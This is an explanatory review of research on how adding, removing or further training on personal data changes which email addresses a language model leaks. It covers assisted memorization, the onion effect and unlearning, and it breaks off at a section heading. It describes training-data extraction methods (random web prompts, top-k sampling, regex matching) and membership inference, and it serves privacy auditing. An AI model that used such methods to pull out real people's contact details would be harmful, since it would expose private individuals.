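# Privacy ripple effects: how adding or removing personal data changes what else a language model reveals

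## The question and the experimental setup

Language models can output parts of their training data word for word, including personally identifiable information (PII) such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. When developers add some people's email addresses to a model's training data, or remove some, this also changes which other people's addresses an outsider can extract. In both cases, addresses that had seemed safe can start to appear.

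The main evidence comes from Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. The six authors are Jaydeep Borkar and David A. Smith of Northeastern University, Matthew Jagielski, Katherine Lee and Christopher A. Choquette-Choo of Google DeepMind, and Niloofar Mireshghallah of the University of Washington. Borkar and colleagues posted the paper in February 2025 and published it that July in the Findings volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. It grew out of a short workshop paper on the removal of addresses, Borkar (2023), in *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?*

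Privacy tests usually examine one finished model, but training data rarely stays fixed. New users opt in to sharing their data, developers scrape the web again or change their filters, and companies train general models further on their own records, which in a field like health care may have to include personal details. Other people want their data removed, and Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to demand that companies delete their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is still disputed whether this right applies to models already trained on the data. Borkar and colleagues asked how these additions and removals affect the people whose data stays in the training set.

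### Training, memorization and unlearning

In pre-training, a developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised collection. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, so comparing two checkpoints shows what the training between them changed.

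*On Memorization* (Authors Alliance, 2026) quotes A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann's distinction between memorization and extraction. On their account, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model by any means. Extraction occurs when a user deliberately causes the model to generate that copy. A successful extraction is therefore evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the data. Borkar and colleagues often write "memorized" for addresses that their test extracted. This shorthand can mislead when an address goes from "not memorized" to "memorized", because it may have been recoverable by other means all along.

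Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define exact unlearning as a procedure where training on a record and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different models. Retraining from scratch without the record meets this standard, but Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, combines their predictions, and retrains only the model whose shard held the deleted record.

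Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the trained model until it behaves roughly as if it had been retrained without the data. *MUBox* (2025) defines this formally, using two small numbers, ε and δ, to limit how far the adjusted model's distribution may be from the retrained model's. Borkar and colleagues tested only exact unlearning, by retraining, and left approximate unlearning to later work.

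### Models and data

The main model is GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To see whether the results held for other models, the team also used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and the three smaller GPT-2 models, which have 774, 355 and 124 million parameters. All of the models went through the further-training experiment, but the paper reports results for adding addresses only on GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2B, and for removing them only on the main setup.

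The team built the first training dataset by inserting email addresses into the whole of WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The addresses came from the public archive of messages from the energy company Enron. The team then joined the passages and cut the result into blocks of 128 tokens. For a second dataset, they inserted Enron addresses into transcripts of congressional hearings from the Pile of Law, a large collection of legal text, and kept the total number of tokens the same.

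Each address occurs exactly once in the training text. Earlier research had found that duplicated text is much easier to extract, and using a single copy rules out duplication of the whole address as an explanation for its extraction. Parts of addresses can still repeat, since two people called John at the same company have different addresses that share most of their tokens. The main runs also made three passes over the data, so the model was trained on each address more than once.

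Planting addresses this way gives the experimenters control but makes the data less realistic. In a real mailbox, an address sits near the names of its owner and their colleagues, whereas here it interrupts an encyclopedia article. It is hard to say in which direction this skews the results. The paper also gives the number of planted addresses only as a symbol, E, so its raw counts are hard to convert into a risk per person. For comparison, Borkar planted 6,523 Enron addresses in WikiText-2 for the 2023 workshop paper, though with the smallest GPT-2.

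Training used batches of eight blocks, so each update drew on about a thousand tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose from zero to a peak of 0.00002 over the first 500 steps and then fell back to zero. Borkar and colleagues ran their experiments five times with new random choices each time, including the order of the data.

### The extraction test

The test descends from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They prompted the original GPT-2 XL with scraps of web text, among other methods, and inspected 1,800 of the outputs. Of these, 604 contained distinct memorized passages, and 16 gave contact details of private individuals. Since OpenAI had never released the training data, Carlini and colleagues had to rank outputs by how suspicious they looked, search the web for matches, and then ask GPT-2's creators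 to confirm them. Borkar and colleagues had assembled their own fine-tuning data, so they could skip the ranking and check every output directly:

1. Draw 25,000 different ten-token sequences at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. (The script that Borkar published in *Assisted Memorization*, the study's code repository, downloads a slice from December 2024.)
2. Give each sequence to the model as a prompt and generate 256 tokens.
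3. Search all the outputs with a regular expression, a pattern that picks out anything shaped like an email address.
4. Look up each address in the training set. A match counts as an extraction; an address that the model made up does not.

The prompts are unrelated to the people whose data is exposed. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a short piece of web text about girls' fencing. The model continued with an employee's real enron.com address, then described a women's national team and its silver medals. The test therefore measures what the model reveals under more or less arbitrary use, and a determined attacker targeting a particular person might extract more.

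Formally, let D be the training set, M the model, and f_M(p) the text that M generates from a prompt p under a given decoding method. An address e counts as extracted if

e ∈ D, and there is some prompt p for which e ∈ f_M(p).

This follows what Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call extractable memorization, where the attacker has to find a working prompt without access to the training set. Their other measure, discoverable memorization, gives the model the exact text that preceded the target in training and checks whether it continues correctly. This is easier for the model, and Borkar and colleagues used this measure only as an occasional supplement. Taken literally, the formula would also count a prompt that contains the address and asks the model to repeat it, but using short random prompts from the web rules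 this out in practice.

### Greedy decoding and top-k sampling

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same model and prompt give the same output every time. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. With k = 1, this is the same as greedy decoding. The study uses k = 40.

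The choice of decoding method matters because greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a memorized text because of a single token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, traced one such case in Pythia 12B, an open model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a training example and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model's top choice was correct for 36 tokens. At the next position the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and did not return to the memorized text, even though every remaining token would have ranked first if that one had been correct. Top-k sampling with k = 40 reproduces the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six tries on average.

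Small probabilities also add up over many prompts. If an output contains a given address with probability q, then n independent outputs contain it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose for simplicity that q is 1 in 25,000 for every prompt. Over 25,000 prompts, the address has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Greedy decoding produces it only if, for at least one prompt, every token up to the end of the address is the model's most likely next token.

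Borkar and colleagues report that top-k sampling extracted up to about 800 times as many addresses as greedy decoding from the same prompts. It is believable that top-k finds far more, but multiplying a greedy count by 800 isn't a safe way to estimate the top-k count. The GPT-2 XL model fine-tuned on all the addresses yields 283 of them under top-k sampling, and an eight-hundredth of 283 is less than one address. Either the largest ratio comes from some other run, or it doesn't compare counts of distinct addresses.

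Top-k sampling has its own drawback, because an address with a 63% chance of appearing can show up in one test and not the next even if the model hasn't changed. Greedy decoding avoids nearly all of this noise, and the team made it their default. They used it to track addresses during further training and after removals, and used both methods when adding addresses. More recent work often measures the probability that a passage will appear. One threshold, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes as very conservative, counts a passage as extracted if top-k sampling with k = 40 would produce it with a probability of at least 0.001. Measuring probabilities would have shown how close each address already was to appearing, whereas the yes-or-no test shows only when it starts to appear.

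### What the test can miss, and the check on the base models

The definition covers every possible prompt, but the test uses 25,000, so its counts are lower bounds. Each prompt produces 256 tokens of output, for a total of 6.4 million. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each open model they studied, and in longer runs they were still finding new memorized text after several hundred billion. Changing the prompt, or attacking a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint, can also bring out different training data (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025).

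An undercount only makes an estimate of total leakage cautious, but it complicates claims about *change*. Because both models get the same prompts, a difference between their outputs comes from the models. Still, if an address appears only in the second model's output, an untried prompt might have extracted it from the first model too. The safe reading is that the address became easier to extract.

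Borkar and colleagues also ran their prompts on the base models, before any fine-tuning, and made sure that none of the planted addresses came out. This check was necessary because the Enron archive is public and GPT-2's training data came from the web, so the prompts might have extracted some of the addresses without fine-tuning. The check doesn't rule out that some addresses were in the pre-training data. They may have left a trace too weak for the test to detect, which fine-tuning then strengthened.

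The team used this test in three experiments. In the further-training experiment, they fine-tuned a model continuously, saved a checkpoint after every 10% of a pass through the data, and tracked when each address could be extracted. This included what they call assisted memorization, where an address becomes extractable only after training on other data. In the experiment on adding data, they fine-tuned ten separate models from the same starting point, on text containing 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the addresses, and compared how many of the same people's addresses they could extract from each. In the removal experiment, they deleted either the addresses they had just extracted or a random tenth from the training set, fine-tuned the base model again on what remained, and repeated the test with the same prompts.

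## Further training on other people's data

Testing every checkpoint in the further-training experiment let the team compare when the model trained on an address with when that address became extractable.

### Four categories

For example, a model might train on an invented address, dana.whitlock@example.com, shortly before checkpoint 1. If the test extracts the address at checkpoint 1, Borkar and colleagues call this immediate memorization. The model then trains on the next tenth of the data. If the test can still extract the address at checkpoint 2, the address counts as retained. Otherwise, it counts as forgotten.

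Suppose instead that the test fails to extract the address at checkpoint 1. The next tenth of the data doesn't contain the address, but may contain dana.morris@example.com or a passage about someone called Whitlock. If the test then extracts the address at checkpoint 2, this is assisted memorization. By checkpoint 3 the model may have retained or forgotten the address, and a forgotten address can become extractable again later.

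A privacy audit at checkpoint 1 would have classified this address as safe. A developer might also expect it to become safer as training continues, since models tend to forget old data. Borkar and colleagues therefore recommend that audits cover everything a model has ever trained on, including data from much earlier stages.

The categories are harder to separate in practice because the model was trained on every address once in each of three passes. The paper doesn't explain how the team classified an address that the model output only after training on it a second or third time. If some of these addresses count as assisted, repetition accounts for part of the effect.

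### How often it happened

In GPT-2 XL, immediate memorization was most common near the start of training. Assisted memorization later overtook it, with a mean rate of 0.03 compared with 0.01. The paper doesn't give a denominator for these rates, so the three-to-one ratio is more informative than either number. Borkar and colleagues report that assisted memorization made up as much as a third of all memorization. That total presumably includes retained addresses, because they also report that over three passes the models had, on average, at least as much assisted as immediate memorization. The pattern was the same for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and the congressional hearings data, but weaker in the three smaller GPT-2 models.

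Five runs of the main setup yielded only 177 assisted addresses, or about 35 per run, though greedy decoding finds far fewer addresses than sampling does.

Borkar and colleagues see no notable difference between the forgetting rates for assisted and immediate addresses, although the assisted rate was slightly higher in all four setups for which they give figures. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the rate was 15.5% for assisted addresses and 12.1% for immediate ones.

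Some forgotten addresses came back, which the team links to new training data that shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) with them. Measurement noise may also explain some of these returns. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the model's probabilities can make an address close to the threshold appear or vanish. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) retested sequences that earlier researchers had listed as extractable from the Pythia family of open models. Between 10% and 20% of them failed the same test, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

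Studies of pre-training mostly find that later data either weakens memorization of earlier text or has little effect on it. In *Hubble* (2025), models' memorization of Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times rose while copies were still appearing in training and fell once they stopped. Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other data kept overwriting memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the training data. For sequences that occur five times or fewer, the effect of other data was close to zero on average. Borkar's planted addresses are more like these rare sequences. Even with an average effect near zero, other data could strengthen memorization of some sequences and weaken it for others, and assisted memorization requires only a few to be strengthened.

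### Two tests of cause

An address that becomes extractable late in training may not depend on the text the model has just read. Perhaps any further training would have made it extractable. To check this, the team took four assisted addresses and used binary search to find when each became extractable. They tested the model halfway through a stretch of training, kept the half in which the address became extractable, and repeated. They then returned to the point where the model had first seen the address and redid the training up to the moment they had found, using data the model had not yet seen. They did this seven times for each address.

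The address surfaced in 35.7% of these trials on average (± 15.9%), or 10 of 28. The choice of data therefore matters, because an address bound to surface anyway would have done so in nearly every trial. Several different sets of data had the same effect, so no single passage was essential. Four addresses are too few to support much more than this, and the team chose them because they had already surfaced once, which favours addresses that surface easily.

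The team then tested whether shared names had made the addresses extractable. For each checkpoint, they built filters for the names in the newly extractable addresses, deleted all matching text from the latest stretch of training data, and retrained from the previous checkpoint. For the invented address above, this would remove passages containing "dana" or "whitlock". Of the 177 assisted addresses, only 10 were still extractable afterwards.

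This is a loss of 94%, but deleting any text would probably have caused some loss. In the rerun test, the address did not surface in about 64% of trials because the data was different. The overlap-removal test changed less of the data, so the loss due to chance should be smaller there. However, Borkar and colleagues don't report what happens when they delete the same amount of unrelated text. Shared names probably explain much of the 94%, but it's hard to say how much.

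They also asked why an address like john.mccarthy@gmail.com might surface when john.williams@gmail.com doesn't. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to tell 192 assisted addresses from unextracted ones with the same first names. About 94% of the addresses it labelled as assisted really were (a precision of 0.937), and it found about 87% of the assisted addresses (a recall of 0.874).

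The strongest feature, with a weight of 7.0, was the number of two-token runs that an address shared with the data seen since the previous checkpoint. The next strongest positive feature, how often the address's domain had appeared, had a weight of 1.7. Overlap with older data had negative weights, down to −2.3 for four-token runs, which suggests that recent exposure to pieces of an address matters more than total exposure. The individual weights are only a rough guide because the features are correlated. For example, every shared four-token run contains three shared two-token runs.

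The precision also depends on the ratio of unextracted to assisted addresses, which the team set at three to one. At a hundred to one, with the same error rates, precision would fall to about 31%. The regression is therefore more useful for showing what assisted addresses have in common than for predicting whose address will leak next.

### Recall or assembly?

These results have a less alarming possible explanation. Many email addresses have a predictable form. After training on many of them, a model could combine a common first name, a surname it has just been trained on and a familiar domain, and happen to produce an address that is in the training set. It would then have assembled the address from parts rather than recalled it. Neither the overlap-removal test nor the regression can distinguish assembly from recall. In the overlap-removal test, deleting every passage that mentions Dana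 or Whitlock removes both a possible trigger for recall and the parts needed for assembly.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that in much of the reported leakage, models reconstruct personal data from cues in the prompt. They tested three multilingual models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on personal data from the models' own pre-training text in 32 languages. For each prompt, they measured how much of the target already appeared in it as an unbroken string. Given the 100 tokens that came before an email address in training, the largest model completed about 1% of addresses correctly. In those cases, the prompt already contained about 90% of the address on average. When the overlap was below half, recovery fell to nearly zero. The models did recover some addresses from prompts that supplied a person's name, but about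 80% of these were Gmail addresses, typically built from the name in a standard way. The models could also reconstruct addresses that had never been in their training data if the prompt contained enough cues.

Borkar's prompts avoid this problem because a random piece of web text contains no part of an employee's address. Luo and colleagues' nearest equivalent is a generic request for email addresses. They again found very little, with the largest model producing 140 real addresses, a true positive rate of 0.29%. However, they studied only pre-training and explicitly excluded fine-tuning. Borkar's models had just been trained for several passes on text full of addresses, so it's reasonable to expect them to recall more.

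*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes a study which reported that fine-tuning leads models to reproduce most of certain copyrighted books. The study counted any run of five or more matching words, but Cooper argues that coincidence is a reasonable explanation for matches shorter than about 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Shorter matches can add up to valid evidence, but only if the same test is also run on text that the model cannot have seen, as a negative control. Cooper does accept the general claim that training on new data can reveal what a model memorized earlier.

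An email address is far shorter than 50 tokens, so the length rule would disqualify nearly all research on leaked addresses. The demand for a negative control is harder to dismiss, especially because Borkar's test counts a match with *any* address in the training set, so a guess has many chances to match by luck. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They prompted a small Llama model with text from private hospital records that it had never trained on. It produced the correct patient or staff name once, but counting any name that occurred anywhere in the records raised the total to 1,940. Names are shorter and more common than full email addresses, so the problem should be milder for Borkar, but some of the matches are probably still luck.

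Even a long verbatim match does not prove that a model was trained on that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted 50-token sequences that a model could complete from its training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, often because near-duplicates or shorter pieces remained in the data. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Jagielski and Choquette-Choo worked on both this paper and the main study.

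Borkar's check on the base models helps only partly, because those models had not yet learned to produce Enron-style addresses throughout their text. The fine-tuned models had, and their sample outputs include made-up addresses that were not in the training data. Some of these could match real addresses by chance. To measure how often, the team could have withheld some real Enron addresses from training and counted how many the fine-tuned model still produced, but the paper reports no such control. The experiment on adding data could supply one, since one of its models was trained on only a tenth of the addresses, leaving the rest as a held-out set.

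Some details do suggest recall rather than guessing. The extracted addresses include ones at smaller organisations, such as New York's electricity grid operator, where a lucky guess needs the right domain as well as the right person. The evidence so far shows that training on other people's data can cause a model to output a real person's address, but not what share of these outputs comes from recall. The person may be about as exposed either way, but deleting their address from the training data won't stop a model from assembling it.

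Using random strings as secrets would make assembly practically impossible. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) planted secrets containing 16 random hexadecimal digits in a model, then trained it further on unrelated data. In 102 runs, the further training never brought back a secret that the model had failed to reproduce beforehand. In many of those runs, though, the model could already reproduce every secret, so there were none to bring back. Random digits also share few fragments with ordinary text, so the overlap explanation would predict little effect. Fan and colleagues say their result neither refutes nor replicates the earlier findings, and they recommend decoys for future tests.

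### Larger models and addresses from pre-training

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, did use decoys. They worked with three finished chat models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters. Any Enron addresses the models had memorized came from their original training, not from data planted for the experiment. Mireshghallah also co-wrote the main study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

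The researchers trained each model on 1,052 factual questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it text to imitate. The questions and answers contained no email addresses. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe them as free of PII, though their printed example is a question about a named person's birthday. Before and after this training, they measured recall, the share of 200 Enron addresses that a model produced within ten attempts when given the owner's name. They also asked the models to list Enron addresses without giving them any names.

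| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Real addresses listed before | Real addresses listed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 | 0.370 | 50 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 5 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0 | 16 |

On DeepSeek-V3.1, the number of recalled addresses rose from 31 to 74. Several checks suggest that guessing does not explain the increase. The researchers had excluded addresses that follow obvious patterns, such as first name, dot, last name. They also tested 100 decoy addresses for invented people, and recall of these stayed at zero throughout. The proportion of real addresses among those DeepSeek-V3.1 listed barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%, so the model was not simply inventing more. It also refused requests as often as before.

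The decoys are an imperfect control because a model would rarely guess their combination of a name fragment and a two-digit number, while some of the remaining real addresses may follow less obvious conventions that a model could still pick up. Zhang and Mireshghallah also report the best checkpoint for each model, which makes the increase look larger. Still, the list request gives no clue to any particular person's address, so the objection about cues in the prompt is weak there.

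A separate team, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), made a more direct comparison in *Sleeping Secrets*. They gave the same further training to two matched models, only one of which had earlier seen the Enron addresses. Recovery of the addresses rose from 42% to 63% in that model and did not improve in the other, though the effect was much weaker for random pairings. Earlier exposure clearly mattered, and the regular form of the addresses seems to have mattered too. The model may faintly remember an address, which narrows the options, and fill in the rest from a familiar pattern.

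The reinforcement learning result counts against the idea that shared fragments trigger assisted memorization. Recall more than doubled even though the training data contained no addresses. Some of the factual questions may have mentioned people who share a name with an Enron employee, which Zhang and Mireshghallah don't measure, but a few shared names seem unlikely to explain so large an increase. Their explanation is that the training gave the models better access to information they had already memorized, including private addresses.

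Both mechanisms could be real. Shared fragments may matter most in a small model that has recently trained on planted addresses, while rewarding a large model for remembering obscure facts may improve its recall generally. If so, a developer who screens new training data for names that resemble those in the old data will address only part of the problem.

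## Retraining with addresses added or removed

A developer can fine-tune the base model again on an updated dataset instead of continuing to train an existing model. Borkar and colleagues did this with datasets that had gained addresses and with datasets that had lost some, and looked at what happened to people whose addresses stayed in the data.

### Adding addresses

To imitate new users opting in, the team shuffled all the planted addresses and nested the ten datasets. The first contains 10% of the addresses, the second contains those plus another 10%, and so on up to the full set. The team trained each model for three passes over its own dataset and gave all ten the same prompts. Apart from the randomness of training, the models differ only in how many addresses they trained on.

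Under top-k sampling, the model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while the model trained on half revealed 57. Doubling the number of addresses led to about five times as many extractions, so the average person in the larger dataset was about two and a half times as likely to be exposed. Under greedy decoding, the number of extractions also rose substantially, but no faster than the number of addresses.

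The clearest evidence comes from tracking the same addresses across models. The model trained on all the addresses revealed about 7.5 times as many of the first 10% as the model trained on that 10% alone. Borkar and colleagues also compared all 45 pairs of models, counting how many of the addresses in the smaller dataset each model revealed. The model trained on the larger dataset revealed more in 41 pairs.

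They calculate that so many pairs would agree by chance less than once in 100 million times. However, this treats the 45 pairs as independent coin flips, when they come from only ten models. If the first model happened to leak unusually little, all nine comparisons involving it would tend to go the same way. As a rough alternative, suppose each model has a single leakage score and every ranking is equally likely. At least 41 of the 45 pairs would then agree with the order of dataset size about once in 5,600 times. That is still strong evidence of a trend, though much weaker than the published figure suggests.

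The number of addresses in the training text grew tenfold while the amount of ordinary text stayed the same, so the later models probably learned to write addresses more often. This may explain the trend, because a model that writes more addresses has more chances to produce any particular one, even if it has memorized each of them no better. The paper plots how many addresses the models generated but doesn't adjust the extraction counts for that number.

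The larger datasets also contain more names and domains that a model could combine into addresses. It's hard to say how much this contributed to the 7.5-fold rise without a held-out set of addresses, but the people concerned are more exposed whatever the cause.

Adding other kinds of text doesn't seem to have the same effect. For *Hubble*, researchers inserted personal data, book passages and test questions into pre-training text. Models memorized the personal data about equally well whether or not the passages and questions were present. Keeping the insertions fixed and increasing the surrounding text from 100 to 500 billion tokens weakened memorization on nearly every task. A developer may therefore protect the people already in the data by adding a large amount of unrelated text, but may expose them by adding many more email addresses.

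### Removing addresses

The removal experiment simulates a developer handling deletion requests in batches. Borkar and colleagues extracted addresses with greedy decoding, deleted them from the dataset, retrained the model, and repeated the extraction with the same prompts.

After the first update, the model stopped revealing the deleted addresses but began revealing others. The team deleted these too and repeated the process. By the fourth update, the prompts produced no training addresses.

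The fourth model may still have been unsafe, because the test gives only a lower bound. A developer running the same loop with top-k sampling would probably need more rounds and have to delete many more people's data.

The team also deleted a random 10% of the addresses, regardless of whether the model had revealed them. This is closer to what happens when people ask for deletion without knowing what the model reveals. The retrained model again revealed addresses that the original had not.

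Retraining alone could have caused some of the new addresses to appear. To check this, the team trained five more models on the unchanged dataset and gave them the same prompts. In all five trials, the models retrained after either kind of removal revealed more unique addresses than these controls.

The controls may be too similar to the original model to be a fair comparison. As the paper describes them, they had the same starting weights and data order, so they seem to differ from the original only because of small numerical effects of the hardware. Removing addresses disturbs training much more. If the team joined the passages and cut them into blocks of 128 tokens as before, a single deletion would shift the boundaries of every later block. A better control would replace each deleted address with neutral text of the same length, or keep all the addresses and shuffle the data.

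Five is also a small number of trials, and the paper's description fits two possible designs. If each trial compared a different retrained model with its own control, all five would favour the retrained models by luck about 3% of the time. If the team compared a single retrained model with five controls, that model would beat all five by luck one time in six.

Borkar and colleagues suggest that the new addresses had been close to extraction all along. To test this, they measured the original model's perplexity on each address, which is low when the model finds a text likely. For an address of n tokens, perplexity is

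exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after seeing the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. They also measured how small each address became when compressed with zlib, a standard compression program, since simple or repetitive strings are easy to predict even without memorization. On strings as short as email addresses, though, compressed size mostly reflects length, so perplexity carries most of the evidence.

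Addresses first revealed after a removal clustered with those revealed at the start, and both groups had lower perplexity than addresses that no model revealed. This supports the idea that the new addresses were already near the threshold for being revealed. It doesn't show that the deletions caused the model to reveal them, because any disturbance to training would be most likely to expose the addresses nearest the threshold. Low perplexity can also mean that an address is easy to guess from its parts.

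### The onion effect in image classifiers

The removal experiment follows an earlier one on image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022). That experiment used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data, on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images.

Their attack compares models trained with and without a particular image. The attacker trains many models on random subsets of the data and records how much higher each one scores its top label for the image than the runner-up. The attacker then checks whether the target model's value better fits the range for models trained on the image or the range for those trained without it. Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models to score how exposed each image was, removed the 5,000 most exposed, and repeated the procedure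 on the other 45,000. The removed images were mostly outliers, such as unusual or mislabelled pictures.

The researchers set the attack to wrongly flag only 0.01% of images from outside the training set. At this setting, it correctly identified 1.5% of the training images before the removal. If the attacker had ignored the 5,000 most exposed images, the rate for the rest would have been 0.1%. After the researchers removed those images and retrained the model, the rate was 0.6%.

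At these rates, 750 images in the full dataset would be identifiable before the removal and 270 after it, rather than the expected 45. The removal therefore reduced the total risk, but the remaining images were about six times as exposed as before. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed examples reveals another.

They tested several other explanations:

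- **Measurement noise:** Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores (a correlation of 0.9998) and agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- **A smaller dataset:** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 hardest to attack, left the attack's success nearly unchanged.
- **Limited capacity:** Removing outliers might have freed room in the model to memorize other images. But when the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another collection, the effect remained.
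- **Duplicates:** The effect also remained after they removed 5,275 duplicate images.

Their explanation is that a few similar images can mask one another. If the training data contains several unusual pictures of the same kind, adding one more changes the model little, so the attacker can't easily tell whether it was included. Once the others are removed, that picture has a larger effect on the model and is easier to detect.

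To test this, they took the ten images whose exposure had risen most, leaving out any with duplicates. They measured exposure as the attacker's advantage over random guessing, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is always right. Removing all 5,000 outliers raised the average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each target raised it by 0.22, more than half of that increase. For ten randomly chosen images, the same procedure raised the advantage by only 0.08. The effect is therefore local and uneven, and someone who could choose which examples to delete might use it to expose a particular target.

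### Do email addresses mask one another?

Borkar and colleagues say their result extends the onion effect to language models. The pattern is similar, but the mechanism is probably different, because similar examples can make membership harder to detect but the text easier to extract.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. Some answers were unique, while others had four near-copies, each with one token changed. For each record, they measured how much including it in training improved the model's prediction of that record. The improvement was about a third as large for records with near-copies (0.50 compared with 1.41), since the model could learn much the same thing from the copies. Yet when they prompted the model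 with the question, its answers for those records scored about five times as high on a standard measure of similarity to the original.

Two addresses that share a first name and a domain are less alike than these near-copies. Still, if the same logic applies, removing similar addresses should make the remaining ones *harder* to extract. That prediction fits the experiment on adding addresses and the role of shared name fragments in assisted memorization. The kind of masking Carlini and colleagues found therefore doesn't explain why removing some addresses would make others extractable.

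Competition for the model's output is a more natural explanation. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that after a certain prompt a model produces address A with probability 0.30 and address B with probability 0.25. The remaining 0.45 is spread over many pieces of ordinary text, each with a probability well below 0.20. (Real models choose one token at a time, but treating each address as a single choice keeps the example simple.) Greedy decoding always gives A, so an audit would never find B. The developer then deletes A from the data and retrains, and the model no longer produces it. What happens to B depends on where A's probability goes:

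| | Probability of B | Greedy output | Chance of seeing B in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | 0.25 | A | 94% |
| After, if everything else gains in proportion | 0.36 | B | 99% |
| After, if only ordinary text gains | 0.25 | B | 94% |
| After, if B also relied on fragments learned from A | 0.20 | B | 89% |

Greedy decoding produces B in all three outcomes, so a greedy test like Borkar's can't distinguish these outcomes, even though B's probability has risen in one, stayed the same in another and fallen in the third. For someone who always uses greedy decoding, B has gone from hidden to exposed. But commercial services commonly sample their outputs, and a user who sampled from the original model would probably have seen B within ten tries. In that setting, the removal may have done little more than reveal a risk that the first audit missed.

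### The conflict over random removal

Competition between addresses can't easily explain why removing a random tenth of them also exposed new ones. Under greedy decoding, the original model produced only a small share of its training addresses, so it would not have produced most of the removed ones. Removing those doesn't free the top position for another address.

The result also seems to conflict with the image study, where random removal had almost no effect. Much of this conflict probably arises because the two teams measured different things. Carlini and colleagues measured the attack's overall success, pooled over many models, so if a removal made some images more exposed and others less, the changes could cancel out. Borkar and colleagues counted any address that had not come out before, and an address that stopped appearing didn't offset one that started. Even a change with no effect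 on average risk would therefore tend to produce a few new addresses, especially under greedy decoding.

On this reading, removing addresses at random mostly changes which borderline addresses the model reveals. The five control models are the main evidence for a larger effect, but their training probably differed too little to rule this explanation out.

A newer study, *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), did find an overall effect of random removal, in image classifiers. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues retrained models after removing a small random set of images, typically 2% of the training data, then ran a simpler membership attack on the images that remained. On CIFAR-10, the share that the attack correctly labelled as training data rose from about 80% to 91% in one of the paper's tables and 93% in another. The researchers attribute the rise to the model fitting the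 remaining images more closely without the removed ones.

This is a surprisingly large change for removing so little data. Carlini and colleagues held the false-positive rate fixed, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't. An attack that labels more images of every kind as training data will score higher on the retained images even if it gets no better at distinguishing them from unseen ones. Fu and colleagues report that the gap between the models' accuracy on retained and unseen images widened, but only from 24.2 to 26.4 percentage points. They don't report retraining on the complete data as a control. Their result is a reason to repeat the random-removal test on more models, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding.

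### How both results can be true

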